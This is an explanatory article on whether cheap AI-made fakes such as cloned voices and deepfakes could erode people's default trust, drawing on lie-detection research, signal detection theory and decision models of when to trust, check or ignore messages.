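# Default trust when deceptive content is cheap: how it might erode and what that would cost

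## What default trust is and why cheap deception might erode it

Default trust is the habit of accepting what other people say without first asking whether it might be false. Conversation, trade and public life depend on it because nobody has time to check more than a small part of what they hear. AI systems can now produce convincing text, images, voices and video very cheaply. For some years, lawyers, psychologists and journalists have worried that this will erode default trust and seriously harm everyone who relied on it.

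An ordinary phone call shows how much people accept by default. A grandmother hears her grandson say that he has wrecked the car, is in jail, and needs money. If she sends it, she has accepted without checking that the voice is his, that there was an accident, that the lawyer who comes on the line is a lawyer, and that the payment will go where he says. For most of the telephone's history that was reasonable, because a relative's voice was about as good a proof of identity as anyone had. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, described this call in a March 2023 alert, which warned that a scammer with a short clip of the grandson's voice and a cloning program can now sound just like him. The agency advised ignoring the voice and calling him back on a number known to be his. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* also suggests asking something only the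 real person could answer, and calling another relative even if the caller begs for secrecy.

These checks have a verification cost, meaning the time, money or delay they require. A few minutes of checking is worth spending on a request for bail money, but not on a request to pick up milk.

Reported losses from this fraud are still small. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints at 22,364, with $893 million in losses, for 2025. Cloned-voice "distress scams" made up a little over $5 million of that, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. Many victims never report, so the true sums are surely higher. But even complete fraud totals would miss the harm at issue here, which is what happens to genuine calls once people start to doubt the voice.

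### Truth default, truth bias and triggers

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma. The truth default is the state in which a listener accepts a message without considering whether it might be false. The possibility of a lie never occurs to the grandmother. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he first blamed this readiness to believe on lazy thinking, but later came to see it as useful and usually correct. He had planned to call his account "Truth Bias Theory" but dropped "bias" partly because the word sounds like a fault.

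Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages true more often than false when explicitly asked to decide. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, measures it as the share of all judged messages that people call honest, and reports that in his own research this share has always exceeded half. Truth bias is easily confused with the truth default, which ends once an experimenter asks "is this person lying?" From then on, the experimenter can measure only truth bias.

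A trigger is anything that makes a listener start to consider deception, such as a known motive to lie, an odd manner, a statement that clashes with something the listener knows, or a warning from somebody else. It doesn't settle whether the speaker is lying. Levine, in *When to believe lies*, points out that his readers will not have wondered whether he really wrote his own book until he raises the possibility, and that most will go on believing him afterwards. A reader who commented under the FTC alert described a trigger that led to the lie being exposed. The caller wanted the matter kept from grandma, who had been dead for years, and when the reader asked when they had last spoken to her, the caller said two weeks ago.

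The listener caught that caller by checking the content of the answer against a fact they knew, which fits the research. People who judge from voice and manner alone do little better than chance, averaging about 54% correct. Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people do much better when they can weigh motives, compare a story with what they know, and look things up.

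Levine argues that trusting by default works well unless deception is pervasive or does serious damage, in which case suspicion helps. Whether the default works therefore depends partly on the base rate, the share of messages in a given setting that are deceptive. Levine also finds that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so AI might raise the base rate without making the general population less honest, by letting those few send a thousand times as many messages.

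### Trust, trustworthiness and distrust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude towards people whom we hope will be trustworthy, from trustworthiness, a property of those people. Either can change without the other. Voice-cloning programs don't make a grandson less trustworthy, but they may lead his grandmother to stop believing him when he calls to say he is in jail, even if it's true.

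Trust also means accepting some vulnerability. Past a certain point, the more people monitor someone, the less they trust that person. Family members who agreed to confirm every request with a second call might be as safe as before but trust each other less. Whether this matters depends largely on how much time and effort the checking takes.

Distrust can be selective, falling mainly on false messages, or generalised, lowering belief in true and false messages alike. Selective distrust, which Levine recommends, would be a healthy response to a flood of fakes, but it requires some way of picking them out. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) brings together two earlier results that show the difficulty. In one experiment, readers saw real Airbnb host profiles, all written by people, and trusted hosts less when a label said they had used an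 AI writing assistant. In six later experiments with more than 4,600 participants, people could not reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones. The paper concludes that distrust of "AI-sounding" text probably falls on the wrong content as often as the right. How much a label reduces trust is less certain, since a larger experiment on labelled misinformation found no significant effect of the label.

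Trust seems most likely to erode where readers believe that some content comes from AI and some does not. Readers in these mixed settings mark down AI-written content, a pattern researchers call the "Replicant Effect". *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) applies the idea to Amazon, where readers cannot be sure who wrote a book and can suspect any title.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A plain accuracy score cannot distinguish selective from generalised distrust. Suppose two people each judge 100 messages, half of them true. If one believes nearly everything and the other doubts nearly everything, both will judge about half the messages correctly.

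| | True messages accepted (of 50) | False messages rejected (of 50) | Correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 47 | 7 | 54 |
| Doubter | 7 | 47 | 54 |

They have the same score but make opposite mistakes. Signal detection theory, a framework that began in the study of perception, separates the two aspects. Sensitivity is how well a person tells true from false, regardless of their general tendency to accept or reject claims. Response bias is that tendency. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use the framework to ask why some people accept false claims. They call the tendency an "acceptance threshold", and a person with a low threshold accepts most claims, true or not.

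The standard measures need only two numbers. Let H be the share of true messages a person accepts and F the share of false messages the same person accepts, and let z turn each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the believer, H is 0.94 and F is 0.86. For the doubter, they are 0.14 and 0.06. Both have a poor d′ of about 0.47. The believer's c is about −1.32 and the doubter's about +1.32, so they differ only in how readily they believe. In these terms, generalised distrust is a move from the believer's row towards the doubter's with no gain in d′, though it would look like progress to anyone who counted only the fakes caught.

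Whether the believer or the doubter judges more messages correctly depends on the share of messages that are true. If 95 in every 100 are true, the believer gets about 90 right and the doubter 18. They do equally well only when half of all messages are false. Hee Sun Park and Levine built a model of lie-detection scores on the same calculation, which multiplies accuracy on truths by the share of truths, multiplies accuracy on lies by the share of lies, and adds the results. The calculation ignores how much harm each mistake does, and believing one cloned voice may do more harm than making a hundred needless callbacks.

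Real people show both leanings. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants identified 79.2% of false news items but accepted only 47.2% of true ones. These figures are rough because the study used only four true items and two false ones. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 154 people rate news fragments on two scales, one for fake or legitimate and one for human or machine. Separate scales are a good idea because people and machines can both write true or false reports. On average, participants' ratings did not differ significantly between human and AI text on either scale. Some people rated most fragments as machine-made and fake, others rated most as human and legitimate, and the rest wavered. Despite its title, the study cannot show whether anyone's default trust has eroded, because it collected only one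 round of ratings. It is also small, and the models it used are now old.

### The claim in five links

The worry that cheap deception will destroy default trust is really a chain of claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. People accept messages by default, and when asked to judge they are poor at detecting deception from the message itself. Laboratory studies of lying and belief test this most directly.
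2. AI makes convincing messages cheap. The evidence comes from experiments in which people try to spot synthetic text, faces and voices, and from trials of synthetic persuasion, meaning content or conversation that AI produces in order to change what people believe or do.
3. The share of deceptive messages rises, or the share that people believe in rises. Fraud reports and counts of fakes speak to the real share, surveys to the perceived one. Alarming news coverage could push up the perceived share while the real one stood still.
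4. People respond with generalised rather than selective distrust. Formal models can show when this would be a sensible response. Experiments that include both true and false items, along with field trials, can show whether it happens.
5. The distrust is costly. Here the material is mostly cases from courts, newsrooms, public authorities and hiring, along with studies of people judging the output of AI systems. Philosophers add an argument about whether people who keep believing are still justified in doing so.

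Surveys need particular care at the fourth link. People's general attitude toward trusting others may have little to do with how they habitually judge what they are told, so a fall in the number who say that others can be trusted may not be a sign of erosion. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites a large replication effort in which more trusting people had a stronger truth bias but were no more accurate, while its own subtitle reports "no evidence for a trust-truth link".

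### How the worry took shape

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), an early and influential warning, law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described software that could fabricate recordings of real people saying and doing things they never said or did. They expected the fakes to become more realistic and harder to detect, and the tools to reach unskilled users too. They also named the "liar's dividend", the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake.

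By early 2026, discussion had shifted from the fakes themselves to the doubt they cause. A week after the White House shared a digitally altered photograph of an arrested protester, a commentary from the journalism institute Poynter (2026) argued that the greatest long-term danger is the collapse of trust in real evidence. In January, Jeff Hancock, founding director of the Stanford Social Media Lab, had told NBC News that AI "will likely, at least in the short term, undermine our trust default". Slashdot's *AI Is Intensifying a 'Collapse' of Trust Online, Experts Say* quotes the remark in context, which is narrower than the headline. Hancock was talking about what people see "in digital spaces", and about a period he expects to last "for a while". In the same report, Renee Hobbs, a professor of communication studies, feared not disbelief but that people worn out by constant doubt will stop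 caring whether things are true.

Hancock's forecast begins with the words "As we start to worry about AI", and the worry itself would cause much of the loss of trust. A fake that nobody notices doesn't weaken the truth default, because it gives the listener no reason to think about deception. Fakes erode trust when someone exposes them or when people hear that they are common, and the warning can then reach far more people than the fake did. For example, an FTC alert about scammers who clone a grandson's voice triggers suspicion in most of its readers without anyone having tried to defraud them.

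There is real doubt about how far such triggers can shift people. Levine reports that even participants he and a colleague had made highly suspicious still believed more often than not, and that he has never seen a tendency to disbelieve in his own data.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by a large margin (a standardised difference of 1.12), and told the two apart far better than people do in lie-detection experiments. But they were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, by a smaller margin of 0.32. This counts against a truth bias for news, though participants were asked to rate headlines for accuracy, so the result doesn't show how people treat stories they scroll past unprompted. Among the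 likely reasons for the doubt, Pfänder and Altay list low trust in journalists, politicians' attacks on the press and deliberate floods of false information, none of which needed AI.

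## Experiments on lie detection and the habit of believing

Most of what researchers know about how well people detect lies comes from one kind of experiment, run with small variations since the 1940s. A researcher asks some participants, the senders, to tell the truth or to lie, for instance about people they met on holiday. Other participants, the receivers, watch, hear or read the statements and decide which are lies. The receivers have no training or equipment and have usually never met the sender.

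Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of such experiments, in which 24,483 receivers judged 4,435 senders. In a typical study, 41 receivers each judged 16 messages from 16 different people, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds. On average they judged 54% of messages correctly, when guessing would have got them 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and only 47% of the lies. (The exact averages are 61.34% and 47.55%, which the abstract shortens to 61% and 47%.)

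Accuracy varies little between studies. The best sample averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one in seven samples exceeded 60%, and Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score to chance. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors did no better than other people who judged the same messages. People who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, barely above chance. Those who read a transcript did better, about as well as those who could see and hear the speaker.

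Bond and DePaulo's explanation is that people expect liars to look tormented by guilt, but most liars excuse their own lies easily and feel little guilt. Honest people who badly want to be believed can look tormented too. On silent video, receivers judged 54% of unmotivated senders truthful but only 47% of motivated ones. Motivation did not affect how honest senders sounded, so an honest person desperate to be believed might be more convincing by phone than by video.

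The studies differed in how suspicious the receivers were. Where receivers caught more lies, they also doubted more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at −0.53), and Bond and DePaulo conclude that the differences came largely from the receivers' threshold for calling something a lie. In signal detection terms, response bias varied a good deal while sensitivity stayed low everywhere, with an average d′ of 0.24, which is the pattern that generalised distrust would produce.

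Critics have long complained that these experiments use students telling trivial lies, but researchers have also tested murderers' lies and lies between lovers. Bond and DePaulo report accuracy within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies and for judges who had known the liar a long time. Most receivers were students, though, and only about 12% of the samples had any special incentive to judge well. Two other limits matter more for default trust. Receivers had to decide on the spot, without knowing the sender's motives or being able to check anything. And in 343 of the 384 samples, exactly half the messages were lies, which is far from normal life.

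### Why the share of lies matters

People judge truths more accurately than lies, a pattern researchers call the veracity effect. Levine credits the idea to Hee Sun Park. The effect follows from truth bias. Receivers in the pooled studies answered "true" about 57% of the time, so they were bound to be right more often when the message was true.

An overall score therefore depends on how many truths the experimenter happened to include, which is what the Park-Levine model calculates:

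accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

With Bond and DePaulo's rounded averages:

- 50% truths: (0.5 × 61) + (0.5 × 47) = 54%
- 90% truths: (0.9 × 61) + (0.1 × 47) = 59.6%, or about 60%
- 10% truths: (0.1 × 61) + (0.9 × 47) = 48.4%, or about 48%

The same averages also imply that a verdict of "lie" is weak evidence that a message is a lie. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 messages are lies. The receiver catches about 24 of the 50 lies, but also wrongly labels 39% of the 950 true messages as lies, which is about 370. So the receiver makes roughly 394 accusations, and 24 of them, or 6%, are right. That is only slightly higher than the 5% chance that any given message was a lie before the receiver judged it.

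| Share of messages that are true | Accuracy when judging each message | "Lie" verdicts that are right | Accuracy when believing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 6% | 95% |
| 90% | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% | 92% | 10% |

The last column is the best argument for default trust from these experiments. At these rates, a listener who believes everything makes fewer mistakes than one who judges each message, as long as more than about 55% of messages are true and every mistake counts the same. Most people would be wrong more often if they tried harder to spot liars by their manner.

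Levine and colleagues tested the model in 2006 by varying the share of honest messages, and found that accuracy followed the predicted straight line. Bond and DePaulo point out that extending that line to daily life assumes listeners are no more suspicious in places where lying is common. They doubt this, and they also expect liars to seek out the settings where people are most trusting. The theories below disagree mainly about how listeners adjust.

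### Truth-default theory

Levine built truth-default theory to explain these results. Believing by default is usually right when most people are honest, and communication would hardly work without it. Levine argues that everyone would otherwise have to assess every piece of incoming information and would be stuck in uncertainty. The evidence that people are mostly honest comes from surveys of how often they lie. *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* (Levine, 2025) lists seven follow-up studies from five continents on the few prolific liars.

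A listener stops believing a message only after a trigger strong enough to raise suspicion. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a review of deceptive communication in autism, proposes that the listener then suspends the default of belief and examines the message. If the evidence of deceit passes a second threshold, the listener judges the message a lie; otherwise, belief returns. A weak trigger should therefore lead to brief scrutiny but no lasting loss of trust in the speaker.

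Levine gives two explanations for why accuracy is just above 50%. A small number of people are terrible liars who give themselves away, which raises the average slightly. For everyone else, seeming honest has almost nothing to do with being honest. Some people seem sincere whether or not they are lying, and others attract doubt even when they tell the truth. People who see someone being questioned believe that person more but don't judge more accurately, although well-chosen questions can bring out useful information.

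In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues published a study of how people had discovered lies outside the laboratory. Few had noticed anything in the liar's behaviour at the time, and most had learned the truth afterwards from evidence, other people or a confession. The deception researcher Nuria Sanchez adds that friends, partners and relatives told most of these lies, that the discovery came hours, weeks or months later, and that several other teams have since replicated the main result. The method misses lies that people never discovered, but the study is still good evidence that people have a way of catching liars that the standard experiment excludes.

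Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who later find out they have been duped shun the liar and warn others, so successful liars have trouble keeping relationships. If that's right, default trust is safe partly because liars are punished once they are found out. This punishment protects people much less against an anonymous caller with a cloned voice, who has no reputation to lose, or against someone who can fabricate the documents and recordings that would normally expose a lie.

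### Believing before doubting

Levine drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's older and bolder idea that people believe whatever they understand, if only for an instant. Gilbert took the idea from the philosopher Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people can entertain a claim first and decide about it later. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares Spinoza's version to a library that tags every novel and leaves nonfiction untagged. The system is efficient, but a new novel looks just like nonfiction until someone tags it. To find out which system the mind uses, the researchers needed to interrupt people after they had understood a claim but before they had finished judging it.

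Researchers told 35 students that they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language, from sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were nonsense, so nobody could draw on prior knowledge. After most sentences, the screen showed the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students had to recall which sentences were true.

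The interruption hardly affected memory for true sentences, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false sentences the figure fell from 55% to 35%, and students more often remembered them as true. Spinoza's account predicts this, because on that account the tone stopped students from tagging the sentences as false. But each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the 35% figure is based on only about 70 answers.

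Gilbert and colleagues then studied decisions with more at stake in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). They gave participants false information about a criminal defendant and had some of them do a second task at the same time. The distracted participants believed more of the false information and used it when sentencing the defendant. Time pressure had a similar effect when other participants judged how much they liked a student.

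Critics accept that distraction can make people credulous but doubt that belief always comes first. *ALIED* (Street, 2015) collects several of their findings. In a 2009 study, Richter and colleagues found that people could reject claims as quickly and easily as they accepted them. Nadarevic and Erdfelder argued in 2013 that Gilbert's effect appears only when people have no background knowledge and the statements tell them little, as with a sentence about twyrins. People might immediately resist a claim about something familiar, such as potatoes.

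Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, reused Gilbert's design, including the distracting tone, with 82 students and silent clips of people lying or telling the truth. Half the students had to answer "lie" or "truth" when they recalled each speaker. The other half could also answer "unsure". The tone produced a bias towards "truth" only in the group that had to choose. If people believe first, the bias should have appeared in both groups, since an interrupted student would already hold a belief. Street and Kingstone conclude that the interrupted students hadn't believed anything yet and were guessing.

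The dispute is unresolved. Gilbert and colleagues had considered guessing as an explanation, and reported that students shown sentences they had never seen were more likely to call them false than true. Street and Kingstone left "unsure" answers out of their analysis, so their result covers only the remaining answers. Both experiments also measure memory for a label, which is quite different from believing a relative on the phone.

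Still, both sides expect a hurried person with only two options to lean towards belief. A grandmother told to send bail money now or leave her grandson in jail is in roughly that position. Hanging up and calling him back would be like answering "unsure", and scammers create urgency to keep her from doing that.

### Epistemic vigilance

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues rejected the idea of automatic belief on evolutionary grounds in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). Communication is useful to listeners only if what they hear is mostly reliable, but speakers often gain by misleading them. Listeners who believed everything would be exploited until they did better to stop listening, and then speakers would have no reason to talk. Since people still communicate, Sperber and colleagues infer that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic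 vigilance.

On this view, people trust and stay vigilant at the same time. Someone walking through a crowd relies on others not to bump into them, but stays slightly alert for anyone careless or aggressive and pays closer attention when they spot one. Listeners similarly monitor whether the source of a message is competent and well-meaning, and whether its content conflicts with what they already know. Checking the content takes little extra effort, because listeners must recall related knowledge anyway to understand what the speaker means.

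Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extended the case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Mercier argues that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns change far fewer minds than people suppose, and that successful messages mostly match what their audience was already inclined to believe. Contrary to Gilbert, Mercier predicts that people too overloaded to evaluate a message properly will fall back on what they already think, and so become harder to persuade.

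Some of the research that Street reviews supports this. Young children tend to believe what people tell them, but by age four they can set that tendency aside when they have better information about the claim. When experimenters make adults distrustful, the adults quickly think of things that contradict what they are hearing. Pfänder and Altay found that people are better at rejecting false headlines than at accepting true ones, which also fits Mercier's view better than the idea that people believe things easily.

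The 54% average is a weak objection to vigilance, because the standard experiment withholds most of the information vigilance depends on. It hides the speaker's track record and motives and uses topics the receiver knows nothing about. In a 2013 experiment by Bond, Howard and colleagues, which Street describes, participants who knew only a speaker's incentive to lie judged almost perfectly. When they could also observe the speaker's behaviour, a poor clue to lying, it interfered with their use of the incentive, and accuracy fell to just under 80%.

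Levine agrees that a speaker's manner is a bad guide to whether they are lying. But he thinks that listeners in the truth default don't check what they hear at all until something triggers suspicion, while Sperber and Mercier think some low-level checking is always going on, perhaps without the listener noticing. This is hard to test, because asking listeners "did you wonder whether that was true?" is itself a trigger.

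### Truth bias as a sensible guess

The psychologist Street offers a third account, the Adaptive Lie Detector account (ALIED), in which nobody has a fixed leaning towards belief. Listeners can use information about the particular statement, such as a confession or a telling detail, and information about the general situation, such as how often salespeople lie. They rely on information about the statement when it is good and otherwise guess from the situation. Because most people are honest in most situations, the guess is usually "true". Truth bias would then be a habit people learned because others were mostly honest, and it could change if lying became common.

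Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested this with 80 participants and a trivia game that had never taken place. They told participants that some players had cheated and every player had denied it. Participants first learned how well each of four behaviours, such as a higher-pitched voice, predicted an honest denial. The researchers controlled the answers, so they could make one behaviour a strong clue and another worthless. They then told half the participants that the game had been easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and the other half that it had been so hard that most must have cheated.

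When the behaviour was worthless as a clue, participants in the easy-game group judged 67% of denials true, and those in the hard-game group judged 41% true. One sentence about the game turned a truth bias into a lie bias, although it changed participants' expectations only moderately. On average, the easy-game group estimated that 45% of players had cheated, and the hard-game group estimated 59%. The background story mattered less when the behaviour was a better clue.

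If fakes become so good that nothing in the message gives them away, listeners will have only their sense of the situation to judge by. On Street's account, a widespread belief that most content is fake would then lower trust in genuine and fake content alike. But the participants were reading one-line descriptions of imaginary strangers, so their responses are weak evidence of how readily people would doubt a daughter's voice.

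Evidence from real lies is mixed. Street cites research in which police officers, who expect suspects to lie, lean towards disbelief. But the professionals in Bond and DePaulo's pooled studies judged 52% of messages true, compared with 56% for everyone else. Street concedes that making people suspicious often weakens truth bias without reversing it, and suggests that people may combine the warning with a lifetime's experience of honest people. Levine's highly suspicious participants fit that explanation, since they still mostly believed what they were told.

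Street mainly objects that truth-default theory's list of triggers is open-ended. Whenever someone disbelieves a message, a supporter can call something the trigger, so the theory is hard to disprove. ALIED is easier to disprove because it predicts which way the bias will move and when it should disappear. But it doesn't explain how people combine several pieces of background information, such as a friend's good record and a news report about cloned voices. Levine and Street later compared their accounts in a joint article, *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

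It is also unclear whether suspicion helps anyone catch lies. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, defend an experiment in which participants who had reason to distrust the situation became worse at judging both lies and truths. They attribute this to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine finds that explanation implausible because the behaviours people look for are mostly uninformative, so relying on them should produce scores near chance, not below it. Even on Levine's reading, suspicion gives people no advantage when they can judge only by the speaker's manner.

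### If lies become more common

If the share of lies in some setting rose from 5% to 20%, truth-default theory predicts that listeners would keep believing until something made them suspicious. Out of every 1,000 messages, they would accept 200 lies instead of 50, and nearly all the harm would come from those lies. Distrust would develop later and unevenly, as people heard warnings or discovered that someone had fooled them, and even then most would probably still lean towards belief. On Gilbert's account, warnings would help less, because people would still accept each false message at first, and those who were tired, busy or in a hurry would often fail to correct it.

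Street predicts that people's readiness to believe will depend on how common they think lies are. If they notice lies increasing, they should become more doubtful, and if they conclude that most messages are lies, they should become biased toward disbelief. Their accuracy would then rise as lies became more common, whereas the Park-Levine model predicts that accuracy falls for people who keep their truth bias. The danger is that people will overestimate how common lies are. If the two groups in the trivia experiment each judged 1,000 messages, 200 of them lies, with no way to tell the lies apart, and believed at the same rates as in the experiment, the doubting group would catch 52 more lies than the trusting group but reject 208 more truths.

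Sperber and Mercier's view implies that people will become choosier about sources. They would keep believing friends, familiar institutions and claims that fit what they know, but discount surprising news from strangers. This would protect them from many fakes, and they would lose little, since most of what matters to them comes from people they can hold to account. It would hurt honest strangers with something unexpected to report, such as a first-time seller or a witness nobody has heard of.

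## Models of what a listener should do as fakes multiply

Psychologists disagree about how listeners will react if lies become more common. How listeners should react is a different question, and the answer depends on how much harm each mistake does, which accuracy scores leave out. A small decision model includes that harm.

Suppose a message is true with probability p. A listener who acts on a true message gains G, and one who acts on a false message loses L. Checking costs c and always reveals the truth. Ignoring the message yields nothing. The expected values are:

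- accept: pG − (1 − p)L
- check: pG − c
- ignore: 0

A listener who checks still gains G from every true message and avoids losing L on the false ones, but gives up c each time. Accepting is therefore better than checking when c > (1 − p)L, meaning that c exceeds the expected loss from not checking. Checking is better than ignoring when pG > c.

If G is 10, L is 40 and c is 2, the listener should accept messages when more than 95% are true, check them when between 20% and 95% are true, and ignore them when less than 20% are true. Suppose 100 honest messages arrive each month, mixed with a growing number of fakes that look exactly like them.

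| Fakes alongside 100 honest messages | Share true | Accept all | Check all | Ignore all | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 920 | 796 | 0 | Accept |
| 25 | 80% | 0 | 750 | 0 | Check |
| 900 | 10% | −35,000 | −1,000 | 0 | Ignore |

The honest messages are the same in every case, and without any fakes they would be worth 1,000 to the listener. With two fakes, the listener loses 80 by being deceived. With 25, the listener loses 250, all of it spent on checking. With 900, the listener stops acting on any message and loses the whole 1,000. A count of successful frauds would fall from two to zero while the listener's losses rose more than tenfold.

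Real checks miss some fakes and reject some honest messages. If a check catches only 90% of fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of honest messages, checking everything in the 25-fake month yields 600 instead of 750. The listener still loses 250 to checking, and also loses 100 to the fakes that get through and 50 to the rejected honest messages.

How hard it is to check a message matters as much as the number of fakes. If c fell to 0.5, a listener facing 900 fakes could check all 1,000 messages, which would use up 500, half the value of the honest ones. If c rose above 8, checking would never be worthwhile, and the listener should accept everything up to 25 fakes and ignore everything beyond that. Higher stakes call for checking sooner. If L were 400, which is closer to the loss from a fake request for bail money, the listener should start checking when one message in 200 is false.

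Listeners have to guess p, and alarming news can distort the guess. A listener who expects 900 fakes but receives 2 will ignore every message and give up 920, while one who expects 2 but receives 900 will lose 35,000. Listeners who trust too little can lose at most the value of the honest messages. Losses from trusting too much have no such limit, so caution makes sense where a single mistake could be ruinous.

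Listeners can also do better through selective distrust, which means treating messages differently by source. Suppose 60 of the honest messages come from known contacts, and all the fakes come from strangers. With 25 fakes, a listener who accepts the contacts' messages and checks the strangers' ends up with 870 instead of 750. With 900 fakes, the listener should still accept the contacts' messages, worth 600, but ignore all the strangers' messages, including the 40 honest ones.

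A model of single messages leaves out how reports on the same question accumulate. Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, simulated communities of 64 rational agents trying to learn whether a new option, such as a new drug, was slightly better than an old one. The agents shared their results and knew what fraction of them were unreliable, but not which ones. In some runs they trusted every report fully, and in others they discounted all reports to match the known level of reliability. Neither policy was best for both accuracy and speed, and speed matters when the question is which drug to give. Nine runs in ten had settled on an answer by step 657 when every agent was reliable, but fewer than a quarter had done so when about three-quarters of the agents reported the opposite of what they saw.

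### The liar's dividend as a probability

Chesney and Citron's liar's dividend also depends on how common people think fakes are. If people think many recordings are fake, they are more likely to believe a politician who calls a damaging one fake. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, express the recording's credibility as a posterior probability, the chance that it is genuine given what the viewer knows. In their example, the viewer knows that the recording has passed an automatic detector and has no provenance credential, a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits.

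Let q be the share of circulating recordings that are synthetic, and v the share of genuine recordings that carry a credential. Let t be the share of synthetic recordings that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine ones that it flags by mistake. Then Bayes' rule gives:

P(genuine | unsigned, passes) = (1 − q)(1 − v)(1 − f) / [(1 − q)(1 − v)(1 − f) + q(1 − t)]

Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as one minus this probability.

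Suppose 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic and none of the 1,000 are signed. A detector that catches 90% of the synthetic recordings and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones will pass 665 genuine recordings and 30 synthetic ones, so a recording that passes is genuine with probability 665/695, or about 96%. If the detector catches only 70% of the synthetic recordings, that probability falls to about 88%.

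If 90% of the genuine recordings carry a credential that nobody can forge, only 70 genuine recordings remain unsigned. About 66 of them pass the detector, along with the same 30 fakes. The credibility of an unsigned recording that passes drops from 96% to 69%, even though the number of fakes hasn't changed, so a missing signature is now evidence against a recording. Given the costs in the earlier example, a listener who used to accept unsigned recordings should now check them.

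Darapaneni and colleagues think this is how credentials are supposed to work. A campaign can sign its recordings so that nobody can plausibly dismiss them as fake. But a bystander with an old phone may have no way to sign, and WhatsApp strips such data from files by default. Few recordings carry credentials today, and as more do, unsigned ones lose credibility slowly at first. If 20% of recordings are synthetic and the detector catches 90% of them, an unsigned recording that passes remains more likely genuine than not until about 97% of genuine recordings are signed.

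The formula assumes that viewers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that voters mostly do not, so only experiments can show how large the dividend is. They also treat the share of synthetic recordings as fixed, though campaigns and platforms influence it.

The formula also leaves out the effect of a denial by the person shown. Suppose that 10% of recordings are fake, that everyone shown in a fake denies it is real, and that only one in five people shown in a genuine recording does the same. A denial then lowers the chance that a recording is genuine from 90% to 64%. If everyone shown in a genuine recording denies it too, the chance stays at 90% after a denial. So the more common false denials become, the less they should help liars, unless they also lead people to overestimate how common fakes are.

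### Lemons and costly signals

The decision model assumed a steady 100 honest messages a month, but in a market, honest sellers may leave. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why, with used cars as the example. In a made-up version, half the cars are worth $10,000 and half $2,000, and only the owners know which are which. Buyers offer about $6,000, the average. Owners of good cars who want at least $8,000 keep them, so only bad cars ("lemons") remain and the price falls to $2,000. Good cars go unsold even though many buyers would have paid $9,000 for one they could identify. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes Akerlof's point that the cost of dishonesty includes "the loss incurred from driving legitimate business out of existence". A listener who ignores every message because of fakes suffers the same kind of loss.

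Messages can disappear in the same way if honest ones take effort to send. A freelancer who writes careful proposals will stop once clients ignore all proposals, and the remaining ones will be worse on average. The comparison fails for a grandson in jail, who will call home even if his grandmother has heard about cloned voices. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, add that dishonest sellers reduce language to cheap talk. In their model, the presence of some honest sellers doesn't make trade more likely unless a traceability condition rules out arbitrage.

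Sellers of good cars can distinguish themselves from sellers of bad ones if they can prove quality cheaply. The best sellers disclose first, buyers think worse of everyone who stays silent, the next best disclose to avoid the same suspicion, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. For the same reason, signing most genuine recordings casts doubt on unsigned ones. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that unravelling often stops partway, because sellers disclose selectively or bury bad news in complicated language.

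Erlei and colleagues also tested how well people cope with lemons. Participants could delegate decisions, such as judging whether a hotel review was fake, to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten that included some lemons, or bad systems. Compared with an ideal Bayesian, participants adjusted too little to the number of lemons, using AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Telling them each system's accuracy helped them avoid the lemons but did not make them delegate more often. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Choosing a tool is different from believing a message, but if people adjust as weakly to fakes, they will go on accepting messages for some time after they should have started checking.

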